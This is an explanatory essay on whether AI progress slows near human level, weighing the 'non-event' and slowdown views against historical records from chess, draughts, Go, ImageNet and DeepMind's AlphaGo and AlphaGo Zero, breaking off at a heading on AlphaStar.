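# Does AI progress slow down at human level?

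## Two views of what happens at human level

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have passed the best human players at chess and Go, and on many other tasks they now score between a novice and an expert. Researchers disagree about whether progress slows as a system nears human ability. Some expect improvement to slow or stop there (the slowdown view), because much of modern AI learns from what people have written and done, and people cannot supply examples better than their own best work. Others regard human ability as an arbitrary point on the scale and expect machines to pass it as fast as they approached it (the non-event view).

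The disagreement bears on takeoff speed, which is how fast AI would go from roughly human ability at most intellectual work to far beyond it. If progress flattens near human level, societies might have years with machines about as capable as people, but otherwise that period could be short.

"Human level" can mean any point in the human range on a task, which runs from a beginner or untrained person to the best human performer. In chess, that range includes both a child who learned the rules this morning and the world champion. A system is superhuman on a task when it does better than the best human performer. A pocket calculator is superhuman at multiplication but cannot write a sentence, so any fair comparison has to go task by task.

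### The non-event view

The usual picture behind this view comes from *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. He observed that in everyday life people think of intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He drew a longer line, with mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, the two humans almost at the same point, and nobody further right.

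His main reason is anatomical. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts (a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus, a cerebellum) and differ only by minor tuning, whereas a chimpanzee's brain differs much more in design. He also thinks the human brain is poorly designed for science, because evolution fitted it to hunting and arguing over the meat. For example, a person needs full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. He therefore sees no reason to treat Einstein as a natural limit.

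Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right. Yudkowsky's essay attributes the objection to a cultural gap between people who grew up on science fiction and people who did not, which doesn't answer it. There is a real dispute about which distance to measure. Yudkowsky measures the distance between brain designs, but the gap between what Einstein could do and what someone who never mastered algebra can do is enormous, however similar their brains are. Which distance matters for a machine depends on how it acquires its ability, which the essay doesn't settle.

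Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, used the picture to claim that AI progress might not slow down at human level. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compared AI research to a railway: "The train might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station." He took the scale from Yudkowsky, as Brundage (2015) noted in a review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously*. In a talk the year after the book came out, which Haas (2015) quoted at length in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom said that many years of hard work lead to a machine as clever as a mouse, many more to a chimpanzee, and more again to the village idiot. Then, "a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten", a leading theoretical physicist.

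That timetable combines two claims. One is that the human range is narrow, so a machine crosses it quickly. The other is that the machine keeps improving at the same speed as it crosses. Either could be true without the other. If the range on some task is very wide, a machine could improve at a steady pace and still take decades to cross it. The non-event view, as the term is used here, includes only the claim about steady speed.

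Bostrom had another reason to expect AI progress to continue past human level. Straight after the railway passage, he quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo any person at intellectual work could also design better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". That is an argument for acceleration, and it applies to machines that do AI research. A chess engine cannot redesign itself by playing chess well, so most single tasks can test only the weaker claim that the rate of progress doesn't change at human level.

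One objection to the non-event view would apply to every kind of machine. Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested, saying it was a guess, that AI might one day run into a wall of exponentially growing complexity, and that human intelligence may face the same wall. If he were right, machines could not become much more intelligent than Einstein. The slowdown view doesn't depend on such a wall. Its supporters can agree with Yudkowsky that intelligence far above Einstein's is possible and still expect that level to be hard to reach, because their reasons concern how machines learn.

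### How the systems learn

A learning system starts with more or less random outputs, and training adjusts it a little at a time. The training signal is whatever determines which outputs become more likely.

Imitation learning trains a program to do what a person did in the same situation. Engineers might show the program a position from a game between two club players and adjust it towards the move that the player to move chose. Pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model, is imitation learning on a huge body of mostly human text. The model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, so that after "The capital of France is" it gives "Paris" a high probability.

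In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries something and receives a score, and training makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. For example, a model might write a thousand solutions to an equation while a program checks the final answers, and training then favours the kinds of working that led to correct ones. When the score comes from an automatic check, such as marking a final answer, running a software test or checking a formal proof, it is called a verifiable reward.

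Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a program plays against copies of itself. A Go program, for example, plays both sides of a million games, and after each game training makes the winning side's moves more likely. The opponent gets stronger as the program does, so the program never runs out of suitable practice. The reward depends only on which side wins, not on how well people play Go, so training reinforces the winning side's moves whether or not any human could have found them.

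Developers often combine these methods, using imitation first so that the system can earn some rewards once reinforcement learning begins. A chess beginner who moves at random will almost never beat anyone and so has little to learn from, and a language model that cannot yet form a sentence will not produce a correct proof by chance.

### Three reasons to expect a slowdown

The first argument is that a model trained to imitate people does best by copying them exactly. Suppose that seven people in ten give the same wrong answer to a sum and three get it right. For each person's answer, the model's training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that answer. A model that reproduces the seven-to-three split has an average loss of about 0.61, while one that gives the right answer nine times in ten, and the common wrong one otherwise, has an average loss of about 1.64.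 Training would therefore push the more accurate model back towards the human split.

The same holds for any task. If *p* is the distribution of human outputs and *q* the model's, the average penalty is

H(*p*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*).

H(*p*) is the variety in what people do, which the model cannot change. KL(*p* ‖ *q*) measures the mismatch between model and people, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when *q* equals *p*. So there is no reward for being better than the source. (The text of millions of people does hold more knowledge than any one of them has, which leaves open how good an exact copy of all of it would be.)

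Another argument for a slowdown is that copying a skill takes much less effort than discovering one. A student can learn in an afternoon a proof that took ten years to find. Human text is a dense record of people's trial and error, and a machine that trains on it can learn the results without repeating most of that work. To learn what the record doesn't contain, the machine must try things out for itself, in the world or in a simulation, and most attempts teach it little. On this argument, progress can continue past human level, but each step takes more effort than the one before.

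The last argument is about the supply of training data. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, has worked it out in the most detail. AI companies improve their data by filtering out poor text, paying experts to record how they do their work, and turning existing software into exercises. All of these methods rely on skills people already have. Above what Davidson calls the human-quality ceiling, AI has to build better examples from scratch. He expects this to slow progress once but not to stop it, partly because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. He concedes that data in many fields has been getting close to the ceiling for some time, and that if software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

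Taken alone, the arithmetic of imitation implies that a pure imitator would stop improving at the level of its examples, whereas the arguments from copying and data supply imply only that further progress would take more resources. Those two arguments also don't apply to a machine that never learned from people, because it never had human examples to make its early progress easier.

David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave a prominent recent statement of the slowdown view. They argued in an essay that progress from human data alone was already slowing (described in TechTalks, *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?*, 2025). In mathematics, coding and science, they wrote, the knowledge available from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’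 Upon Us?*, 2025). They propose changing the training signal so that systems learn from the results of their own actions, and they present this as the path to superhuman intelligence. Both men have spent their careers on that method, which is a reason to check their claim against the record.

### Stall, bend and non-event

Checking it requires some care about what "slowing down" means. Take an invented task on which a beginner scores 40 and the best person in the world scores 100. A system scores 20 in its first year and gains 20 points a year, so that it draws level with beginners in year two and with the champion in year five. From there it could go on in any of these ways:

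| | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bend | 80 | 100 | 105 | 110 | 115 |
| Non-event | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 |

In a stall, progress stops; in a bend, it continues at a lower slope, here five points a year; and in a non-event, the slope stays the same. The bent line still ends above every human's score, so a superhuman score alone does not refute the slowdown view. Testing that view requires comparing the slopes before and after the line crosses human level.

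The system in this example crosses the human range in three years, because the range is 60 points wide and the system gains 20 points a year. If the champion had scored 400, crossing the range at the same rate would have taken 18 years. A long stay inside the human range can therefore look like a slowdown even when progress is steady.

A test with a maximum score flattens the line of progress near the top. A program that labels 96 percent of photographs correctly, for example, can gain at most four more percentage points, whatever its method. Chess and Go avoid this problem because the Elo rating, the usual scale of playing strength, has no upper limit. A given difference in Elo ratings also always means the same expected score, so a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent in games between them. Increased spending can also hide a slowdown. If a company triples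 its budget in year six, the line may stay straight even though each dollar buys less improvement than before.

Where progress slows matters as much as whether it slows, because progress in any technology can slow for reasons that have nothing to do with people. To support the slowdown view, the slowdown should come near the level of the people who supplied the training examples, which may be well below the champion's. For example, a program that learned only from club players should start to improve more slowly at around club strength.

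### What each view predicts

The two views can now make predictions about any system, provided that its training signal is known.

| The system learns from | Non-event view | Slowdown view |
|---|---|---|
| Human output | Same slope through the human range and beyond | A bend near the level of the examples, then a stall if no other signal takes over |
| Results | Same slope | Same slope |
| Human output first, then results | Same slope; any change of pace has no link to human level | A bend near the level of the examples, then faster progress after the switch |

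Both views imply that systems that learn only from results should not slow down at human level, so a program that taught itself a game and surpassed the champion does not favour either view. If such programs regularly slowed down at human level, that would be evidence against both views and would make Bengio's wall much more plausible.

The two views differ most about systems that learn only from human output. The non-event prediction for these systems is inferred, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote before large language models and did not discuss training on human text in these passages. Someone who shares their outlook could reasonably accept that pure imitation levels off, as a special case. The remaining disagreement would be much smaller. It would concern how soon developers can add another training signal and how well that signal works on tasks where nobody can easily check the answer.

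Systems that switch partway from learning from human examples to learning from results are the most common kind today and the hardest to interpret. If developers make the switch before the examples run out, no slowdown appears, and supporters and opponents of the slowdown view can explain the steady progress equally easily. The view would be unfalsifiable if every case were like that, but other cases could prove it wrong. A system trained only on human examples might keep improving at full speed well past the people it learned from, or a system that had stopped improving near the level of its examples might gain nothing from switching to results. The cleanest evidence comes from comparing two versions of one system on the same task, one limited to human examples and the other free to learn from results.

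## Chess, draughts, Go and image recognition: how long the crossing took

Twentieth-century chess programs followed instructions written by their programmers and did not imitate anyone. A slowdown at the strength of the best human players would therefore suggest something like Bengio's wall.

A program of this kind looks ahead through possible moves and replies and scores the positions it reaches, as Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) explain in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. With ten possible moves at every turn, looking four turns ahead means scoring 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means scoring a million. The scores come from rules of thumb. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan gives typical values of about 500 for a rook and 850 to 1,000 for a queen, on a scale where a pawn is worth 100, with adjustments for things like the safety of the king.

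Those rules encode human chess knowledge, so people contributed more than the machinery, though a club player could have written many of the rules. They produced formidable play when IBM's Deep Blue applied its own version to 200 million positions a second.

### The crossing times

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, looked up when machines first played chess, draughts and Go as well as a human beginner and when they first passed the best human. It did the same for image recognition, using a trained person in place of the best player.

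| Task | First attempt to beginner level | Beginner to top human level |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years (1957–2006) |
| Draughts | under 10 years | over 33 years (before 1961 to 1994) |
| Go | under 19 years | over 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) |
| ImageNet image recognition | over 14 years | 3 years (2012–2015) |

The end points are less certain than they look in the table. For chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses an Elo rating of 800 for a beginner and 2882 for the best human, Magnus Carlsen's peak in May 2014. The start date comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who put a program at about 800 in 1957, but AI Impacts could not find where he got the number. The end date is 2006, when the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) rated a program called Rybka at 2902. Deep Blue had beaten the world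 champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match does not establish a higher rating. If 1997 is used as the end date instead, the crossing took 40 years.

The dates for draughts are less certain. Arthur Samuel showed his program on television in 1956, and in 1962 it beat a man who became Connecticut state champion four years later, so it had passed beginner level by then. The end date is 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer. Chinook never beat Tinsley, so calling it superhuman is generous. Most of this history comes from Wikipedia, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) warns that Wikipedia's accounts conflict.

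*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about the early programs, which had no ratings because they rarely played in human tournaments. It dates the end of the crossing to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. AlphaGo learned to play, but the programs that had covered most of the distance before it did not, so only the earlier part of the Go record is evidence about programmed machines.

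Even allowing for large errors in the dates, the crossing took decades in all three board games. Poker looks similar. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that followed AI Impacts' method, counted 18 years from a better-than-average program for limit Texas hold 'em in 1997 to an unbeatable one in 2015.

### Did chess programs slow down at the top?

The human range in chess is 2,082 rating points wide, from 800 to 2882. Computers crossed it in 49 years, an average of about 42 points a year. An average can hide a change of speed, so testing for one requires dated ratings from below, inside and above the range.

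Chess has no usable period of progress below the human range, because machines seem to have entered that range as soon as they could play at all. The first program able to play a complete game dates from about 1957 and is probably the one that Moravec rated at 800.

For the rest, the SSDF has tested programs against one another on standard hardware since 1984. Its first leader, the Novag Super Constellation, had a rating of 1631, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. AI Impacts gives the leading ratings for 2006 and July 2020, and Sandin (2023), in *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31*, gives the one for the end of 2023. With Moravec's figure in front, the record looks like this:

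| Years | Best program's rating | Points a year | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1984 | 800 to 1631 | 31 | inside the human range |
| 1984–2006 | 1631 to 2902 | 58 | inside the human range |
| 2006–2020 | 2902 to 3558 | 47 | above it |
| 2020–2023 | 3558 to 3586 | 8 | above it |

Progress clearly did not stall at human level, though whether it slowed depends on the comparison. From 2006 to 2020, it was slightly faster than the 42-point average for the whole human range, but about a fifth slower than in the 22 years just before the crossing.

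The drop from 58 to 47 may be somewhat larger than it appears. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the SSDF lowered its scale several times, including by about 70 points in 1989 and by 100 in 2000, when the top ratings had become too high compared with human ratings. If nobody revised the older figures to match, programs improved faster before 2006 than the table shows.

Slower hardware growth, which has nothing to do with human ability, could account for much of the drop. The leading program ran on a 4-megahertz processor in 1984, a 1,200-megahertz one in 2005 and a 3,600-megahertz one in 2020. Clock speed rose 300-fold while the machines were climbing through the upper human range and only threefold afterwards. Clock speed is a crude measure, because newer chips also do more in each cycle, but the difference is large. The SSDF also changes its test machines in steps. In 2008 it introduced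 faster computers at the same time as a new version of Rybka, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found a jump that year worth four years of ordinary progress.

*ELO progression measured by year* tabulates the best single-processor program on the CCRL, another rating list for chess engines, in years when engines were already above human level. The top rating rose from 2921 in 2006 to 3506 in 2021, or 39 points a year. The gain was about 41 points a year in the first five years, 35 in the next five and 41 in the last five. The list starts too late to show the crossing itself, but 15 years of improvement at this pace show that engines did not hit a limit just above human level.

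Time on the calendar is not the only thing to measure progress against. Thompson and colleagues compared the ratings of 31 chess programs, from 1957 to 2019, with the computing power each one used, and found that

rating ≈ 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(computing power).

Each tenfold increase in computing was associated with about 242 more points, both for the novice-level programs of the 1950s and for the superhuman ones of the 2010s. Over the whole period, the programs gained 37.6 points a year and used 38 percent more computing each year. An increase of 38 percent is 0.14 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the extra computing corresponds to about 34 of the 37.6 points.

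Chess programs became harder to improve as they got stronger, with each further 242 rating points requiring ten times the computing of the previous 242. This was true at every level of play, because each extra turn of looking ahead multiplies the number of positions. Ratings still rose at a roughly steady rate because computing power grew exponentially.

The fit has two weaknesses. The programs scatter around the line by about 180 points, enough to hide a mild bend. Software also improved over the same decades as hardware, so a correlation cannot cleanly separate their effects. Thompson and colleagues mention a test suggesting that a modern program on a 1994 desktop chip would have played at Kasparov's level.

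The flat stretch after 2020 needs a different explanation, since it begins hundreds of points above any human. Part of it may be noise. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) rated the program Leela at 3610 after 297 games, but by December, after 600 games, the same version's rating had fallen to 3586.

Draws are probably a bigger factor. In a match Ed Schröder reported in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Stockfish 18 and Leela drew 2,196 of their 3,000 games. Nearly everyone in the field believes that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw. If that is right, a program close to perfection cannot beat its nearest rivals often enough to pull away from them, and its rating stops rising even though the Elo scale has no top. Carlsen at his peak would be about 700 Elo points behind these programs, and under the Elo formula he would be expected to score less than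 2 percent against them.

Draughts and Go provide less evidence than chess. Draughts has no comparable rating series. In Go, Thompson and colleagues found an average gain of 84 Elo points a year, with a marked improvement in 2006, when programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search. In this method, a program plays out many continuations at random and favours the moves that win most often. It brought programs up to the level of an advanced amateur, and only on a small board, so the change of pace came at a strength far below the champions'.

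### How wide is the human range?

Crossings that last for decades are hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's drawing, which puts the village idiot and Einstein almost together on a scale of intelligence. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* also argues against the drawing, on the grounds that people range from complete inability to world-champion level on most tasks. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero, while someone scored 100.

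The page also answers the argument that people with similar brain anatomy should have similar abilities. Runners' bodies have nearly the same design, yet the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as quickly as mediocre ones. Similar brains could differ as much in what they can do. This might be partly because every generation acquires new harmful mutations, which natural selection removes only slowly. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but this is little evidence of how hard the machine was to design or would be to improve.

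As AI Impacts recognises, if mutations guarantee wide variation among people whatever intelligence is like, then that variation is weak evidence for either fast or slow AI progress. The record of game programs is better evidence because it shows how long engineers took to get from a poor human player's performance to a champion's, although it is limited by the fact that most of the cases are board games.

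Scott Alexander at first found Yudkowsky's argument convincing and used Go to support it. In 1997 the best Go program needed a large handicap in its favour to beat an 11-year-old, and as late as September 2015 no program was known to have beaten a professional on equal terms. Six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. After seeing Grace's longer record, Alexander concluded that he had been looking at only the last part of a long improvement. In his Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), he tried to explain how the human range could be so wide when human brains are so alike.

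Alexander thought mutations left too much unexplained, because the difference between a mouse and an ordinary person still seemed far greater than the difference between an ordinary person and Einstein. He also suggested that the brain may be poorly suited to chess. He imagined a girl whose powerful gaming computer is locked so that it runs only Minecraft, and who has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. The computer is fast, but her calculator is very slow. Perhaps most people play chess in a similarly roundabout way, and strong players have found a way to use more of the brain's power. If so, human ability should vary widely in chess and only narrowly in tasks the brain evolved to do. Alexander gave driving as a counterexample, because it uses vision and movement, yet self-driving cars seemed to him in 2017 to have stalled for some time between the worst human drivers and the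 best.

He also considered whether "human level" might be an average of very uneven abilities. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than any person but copes worse with ice on the road, so its overall performance may fall within the human range. Chess programs were somewhat uneven too, since people could still find weaknesses in them long after Deep Blue's victory. But he found it surprising that such averages fall within the human range so often.

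Alexander was left with the possibility that the range really is vast. Suppose mice score 10 on some scale of intelligence, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that reached the chimpanzee's score in five years would, at the same speed, need another 45 to reach Einstein's. Alexander found this both reassuring and worrying, because if evolution produced such a large increase in such a short time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, and AI could then improve faster than chess programs did.

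These replies seriously weaken the claim that the human range is narrow, but not the claim that progress is steady, which Alexander assumes in his figure of 45 years. A supporter of the non-event view can give up the first claim, at least for chess, and keep the second.

### ImageNet and the trouble with percentages

Image recognition fits Yudkowsky's drawing much better than chess does, because programs took a long time to reach the human range but a short time to cross it. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In the usual test, a program sees a picture, picks five of 1,000 categories, and is marked correct if the picture's label is among them.

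AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) bases beginner level on five people, a mix of its staff and their friends, who took the test and made errors on 11 to 26 percent of images, with a median of 19 percent. Trained human level is based on one person, who practised on a few hundred images and then made errors on 5.1 percent of 1,500 others. The neural network AlexNet passed the untrained group's median in 2012 with 15.3 percent errors, and a network by He and colleagues passed the trained person in 2015 with 4.5 percent.

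This is weak evidence of how well people can do the task. Chance could move a result from 1,500 images by about one percentage point either way, so 4.5 percent is not clearly better than 5.1. Hardly anyone practises the task, and a gifted person who spent years on it might do much better. Still, the crossing is also short with other end points. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* set beginner level at twice the trained person's error rate and superhuman level at half of it, and found that the crossing took four years, from 2013 to 2017.

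Alexander's idea about tasks that suit the brain would explain the contrast with chess. An "untrained" adult has been recognising objects since infancy and so starts close to the top of the human range, while a chess beginner has had no such practice. The crossing was also faster because it coincided with the arrival of deep neural networks, which improved image recognition very quickly.

On a graph of accuracy, progress on ImageNet appears to slow down just as programs reach human level. Part of this apparent slowdown comes from plotting accuracy instead of error rate. Suppose a program's error rate halves every year, from 40 percent to 20, 10, 5 and 2.5. Its accuracy rises by 20 points, then 10, 5 and 2.5. A trained person scores about 95 percent, where the yearly gains are already small, so steady improvement looks like a slowdown at human level.

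The remedy is to plot the logarithm of the error rate, on which removing the same share of the remaining errors each year gives a straight line. The two measures disagree about what happened at the crossing:

| Year | Error rate | Accuracy gained, points a year | Remaining errors removed, share a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | |
| 2012 | 15.3% | 6.5 | 26% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 4.3 | 34% |
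| 2015 | 3.6% | 3.1 | 46% |
| 2017 | about 2.6% | 0.5 | about 15% |

Progress slowed throughout when measured by accuracy. Measured by the share of errors removed, it sped up until 2015, by which time the error rate had fallen below the trained person's 5.1 percent, and then slowed. Putting the error rate on a logarithmic scale therefore removes the apparent slowdown before the crossing but leaves one just after it.

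Faulty labels can explain at least part of the remaining error. People wrote the labels used to grade the programs, and *AI Performance on Human Tasks* cites a finding that about 6 percent of ImageNet's labels are wrong. A program can still score above 94 percent because it gets five guesses, which can often include both the mistaken label and the right one. But some correct answers will count as errors however good the program becomes.

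The same project describes how researchers sorted the errors of a 2016 system that had an error rate of 3.3 percent. Some pictures had the wrong label, and in others the label named something that hardly stood out. Some labels meant nearly the same thing, so a program could be marked wrong for answering "monitor" when the label was "desktop computer". According to the project, the system was at fault in only 43 percent of its errors. That makes about 1.4 percentage points of genuine error and 1.9 points caused by the labels. If the 1.9 points stayed fixed, a later system with a measured error rate of 2.6 percent would have halved the genuine errors. The published figure would have fallen by only about a fifth, and taking logarithms would not correct for the difference.

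ImageNet also differs from the board games in that the networks learned from human labels. The slowdown view therefore predicts that progress will slow near the accuracy of the labels, which is not the same as the level of the person who took the test. "Delving Deep into Rectifiers", the paper on the first system to beat the 5.1 percent figure, reports that people's errors came mostly from confusing similar categories, such as breeds of dog, or from not knowing that the right category existed. The labels contain those distinctions, so a network could outscore the trained person by learning the labels well, and then level off where the labels become unreliable. Because the same labels are used to train the networks and to mark their answers, a limit on what the networks can learn and a limit on what the test can measure would appear at about the same place.

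## AlphaGo and AlphaStar: the same game with and without human data

Go avoids the problem with ImageNet's labels because the rules decide who won. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built one Go program that began by copying people and another that never saw a human game. In the video game StarCraft II, DeepMind measured a program before and after it switched from learning from human examples to learning from the results of its games. These projects are the nearest thing to a controlled comparison of training signals.

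### AlphaGo: imitation, then self-play

A Go player has about 250 legal moves on each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can search all the continuations. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo used neural networks to select which continuations to examine.

The first network learned to imitate human moves from 30 million positions in games played on an online Go server. On positions it had not trained on, it picked the human move 57.0 percent of the time, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier program.

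DeepMind then copied this network and improved the copy by self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions. The self-play network won more than 80 percent of its games against the imitation network, a lead of more than 240 Elo points. DeepMind also trained a value network to estimate who would win from a given position, using 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game.

In matches, AlphaGo combined these networks with Monte Carlo tree search. One network proposed moves, and AlphaGo evaluated the resulting positions using the value network and quick play-outs to the end of the game. The imitation network was better at proposing moves than the self-play network, although it was the weaker player. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

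Their results also allow a rough estimate of how strong imitation was without search. The self-play network, choosing its moves without looking ahead, won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, an open-source program ranked two amateur dan, which is a lead of about 300 rating points. The self-play network was also more than 240 points ahead of the imitation network, so the imitation network was at most about 60 points better than Pachi, if the ratings add up in the usual way. Amateur dan grades run up to nine, with professionals above them, so copying experts had produced a decent amateur. The imitation network found the expert's move a little over half the time, which left it plenty of chances to lose the game with its other moves.

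AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Human moves, self-play and search all contributed to these wins, so they don't show how strong the program would have been without the human moves.

### How AlphaGo Zero learns without a teacher

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, took the human games away. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play in 2017 and knew only the rules. It has a single network, which gives every legal move a probability and also estimates who will win. Training repeats three steps:

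1. **Search.** Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by the network. This takes about 0.4 seconds and usually finds a better move than the network would have played by itself.
2. **Play.** The program plays the moves that the search prefers, for both sides, until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
3. **Train.** Training adjusts the network so that it gives high probabilities to the moves the search preferred and predicts the actual winner more accurately.

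The next round of search starts from a better network. Suppose that in some position the network gives move A a probability of 60 percent and move B only 10 percent. The search follows A for a few turns, finds that A loses a group of stones, and spends most of its remaining simulations on B. Training then raises the probability the network gives B. When a similar position comes up later, the network favors B from the start, and the search can use its 1,600 simulations to explore what happens after B.

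For each position, the training penalty is, apart from a small term that keeps the network's internal numbers from growing too large,

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) log *q*(*a*).

Here *z* is the result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and *v* is the network's estimate of it. For each move *a*, *π*(*a*) is the probability the search assigns and *q*(*a*) is the network's own. The second part is the same penalty as in imitation learning, with the search replacing the human expert. So AlphaGo Zero also learns by imitation, and in any one round it can do no better than match its examples. It keeps improving from round to round because the examples come from the network plus a search, so they get better whenever the network does.

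The results of the games keep this training from being circular. If the network overrates some kind of position, it will keep losing from it, and training then corrects the estimate. DeepMind added two other safeguards. Random noise in the search made the program occasionally try moves it would otherwise have ignored, and a new version of the network replaced the current best one only if it won more than 55 percent of 400 games against it.

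Search remained important after training. The final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching and 5,185 when it searched first.

### The same network trained both ways

AlphaGo Zero is best known for its 100–0 win against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Most of the gap between the two programs may have had nothing to do with human data, because they also had different networks. When Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on identical data, the two main design changes each added about 600 Elo points. Together that makes about 1,200 points, and the final version of AlphaGo Zero was only 1,446 points ahead of AlphaGo Lee.

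The same team ran a better test. They trained two networks with AlphaGo Zero's design for three days each, one on human games from the online server and the other by self-play. Both then used search when they played.

| | Human games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional players' moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |
| Playing strength | ahead at first | ahead within 24 hours |

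(The error in the second row would be 0.25 for a network that rated every game as even.)

The self-play network was worse than the network trained on human games at predicting professionals' moves, but it was better at judging who was winning and became a much stronger player. This is consistent with the fact that imitation trains a network to match human moves rather than to win.

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the human games were a fixed collection, while the self-play network produced 4.9 million new games in three days. The team also gave game results only a hundredth of the weight in the human-trained network's training, to stop it from memorising who had won each game. A larger collection of human games might have helped it judge positions better. But the slowdown view is partly about a limited supply of examples, and self-play removed that limit.

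AlphaGo Master, another version, shows that learning from human games first need not hold a program back permanently. After that stage, it trained through the same loop as AlphaGo Zero, and it kept some hand-written features of the older programs. In January 2017 it beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human data, later beat it 89–11, though Master's hand-written features could account for some of the gap.

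### Did progress slow down at human level?

Silver and colleagues plotted AlphaGo Zero's rating against its hours of training and reported that learning "progressed smoothly throughout training". The curve climbs very steeply for most of the first day and much more gently after that.

AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, and its 4–1 win over Lee Sedol suggests that he was about 240 points weaker. That would put a top human player near 3,500, although five games allow only a very loose estimate. AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, gaining an average of more than 100 points an hour even if we count from a rating of zero, which is better than random play. A second run, with a network twice as deep, took 40 days to finish 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. At the first run's average pace, gaining those 1,446 points would have taken about 14 hours.

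So learning slowed a great deal at roughly the point where the program was reaching professional strength. The program used no human examples, so running out of them can't explain the slowdown. At first sight this looks like evidence for Bengio's wall.

There are good reasons to doubt that reading. Part of the early steepness may be an artefact of the scale, because the ratings come mostly from games between successive versions of the program. Silver and colleagues warn that such ratings come out unrealistically high unless games against people anchor them. A version that has just learned to stop wasting stones will easily beat the version from an hour before, which adds hundreds of points even though it still plays badly. Training runs also tend to flatten at whatever level they reach, because the easiest mistakes disappear first. And a barrier at human level should have stopped the larger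 network too, but that network ended more than 1,000 points above any person.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied the method to chess and to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Their program, AlphaZero, reached a superhuman level in both games within 24 hours of training and beat the chess engine Stockfish.

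Hours of training are also the wrong measure for a question about the pace of research. What matters there is how much stronger DeepMind's best program became from one month to the next:

| Program | Played in | Training | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | the same, with larger networks and more self-play | 3,739 |
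| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | human games, then the loop of search and training | 4,858 |

The first step took DeepMind past Lee Sedol and added 595 points in five months, or 119 a month. The second started above his level and added 1,119 points in about ten months, or 112 a month. Three programs are too few to establish a trend, and they ran on different hardware. Still, the pace was almost the same after DeepMind passed him, as expected on the non-event view. This also fits the slowdown view, because self-play had become the main source of improvement before the program reached the top of the human range.

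Programs also learn skills in a different order from people as they move through the human range. After three hours, AlphaGo Zero focused greedily on captures, much like a human beginner, and after 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and influence. But it learned to read ladders, a chasing sequence that teachers show to beginners, only much later. It found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, then abandoned some of them for previously unknown variations. Because its abilities were uneven, like those of Alexander's self-driving cars, its record of wins is the only measure that gives a single time at which it reached human level.

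### AlphaStar: when self-play needs people

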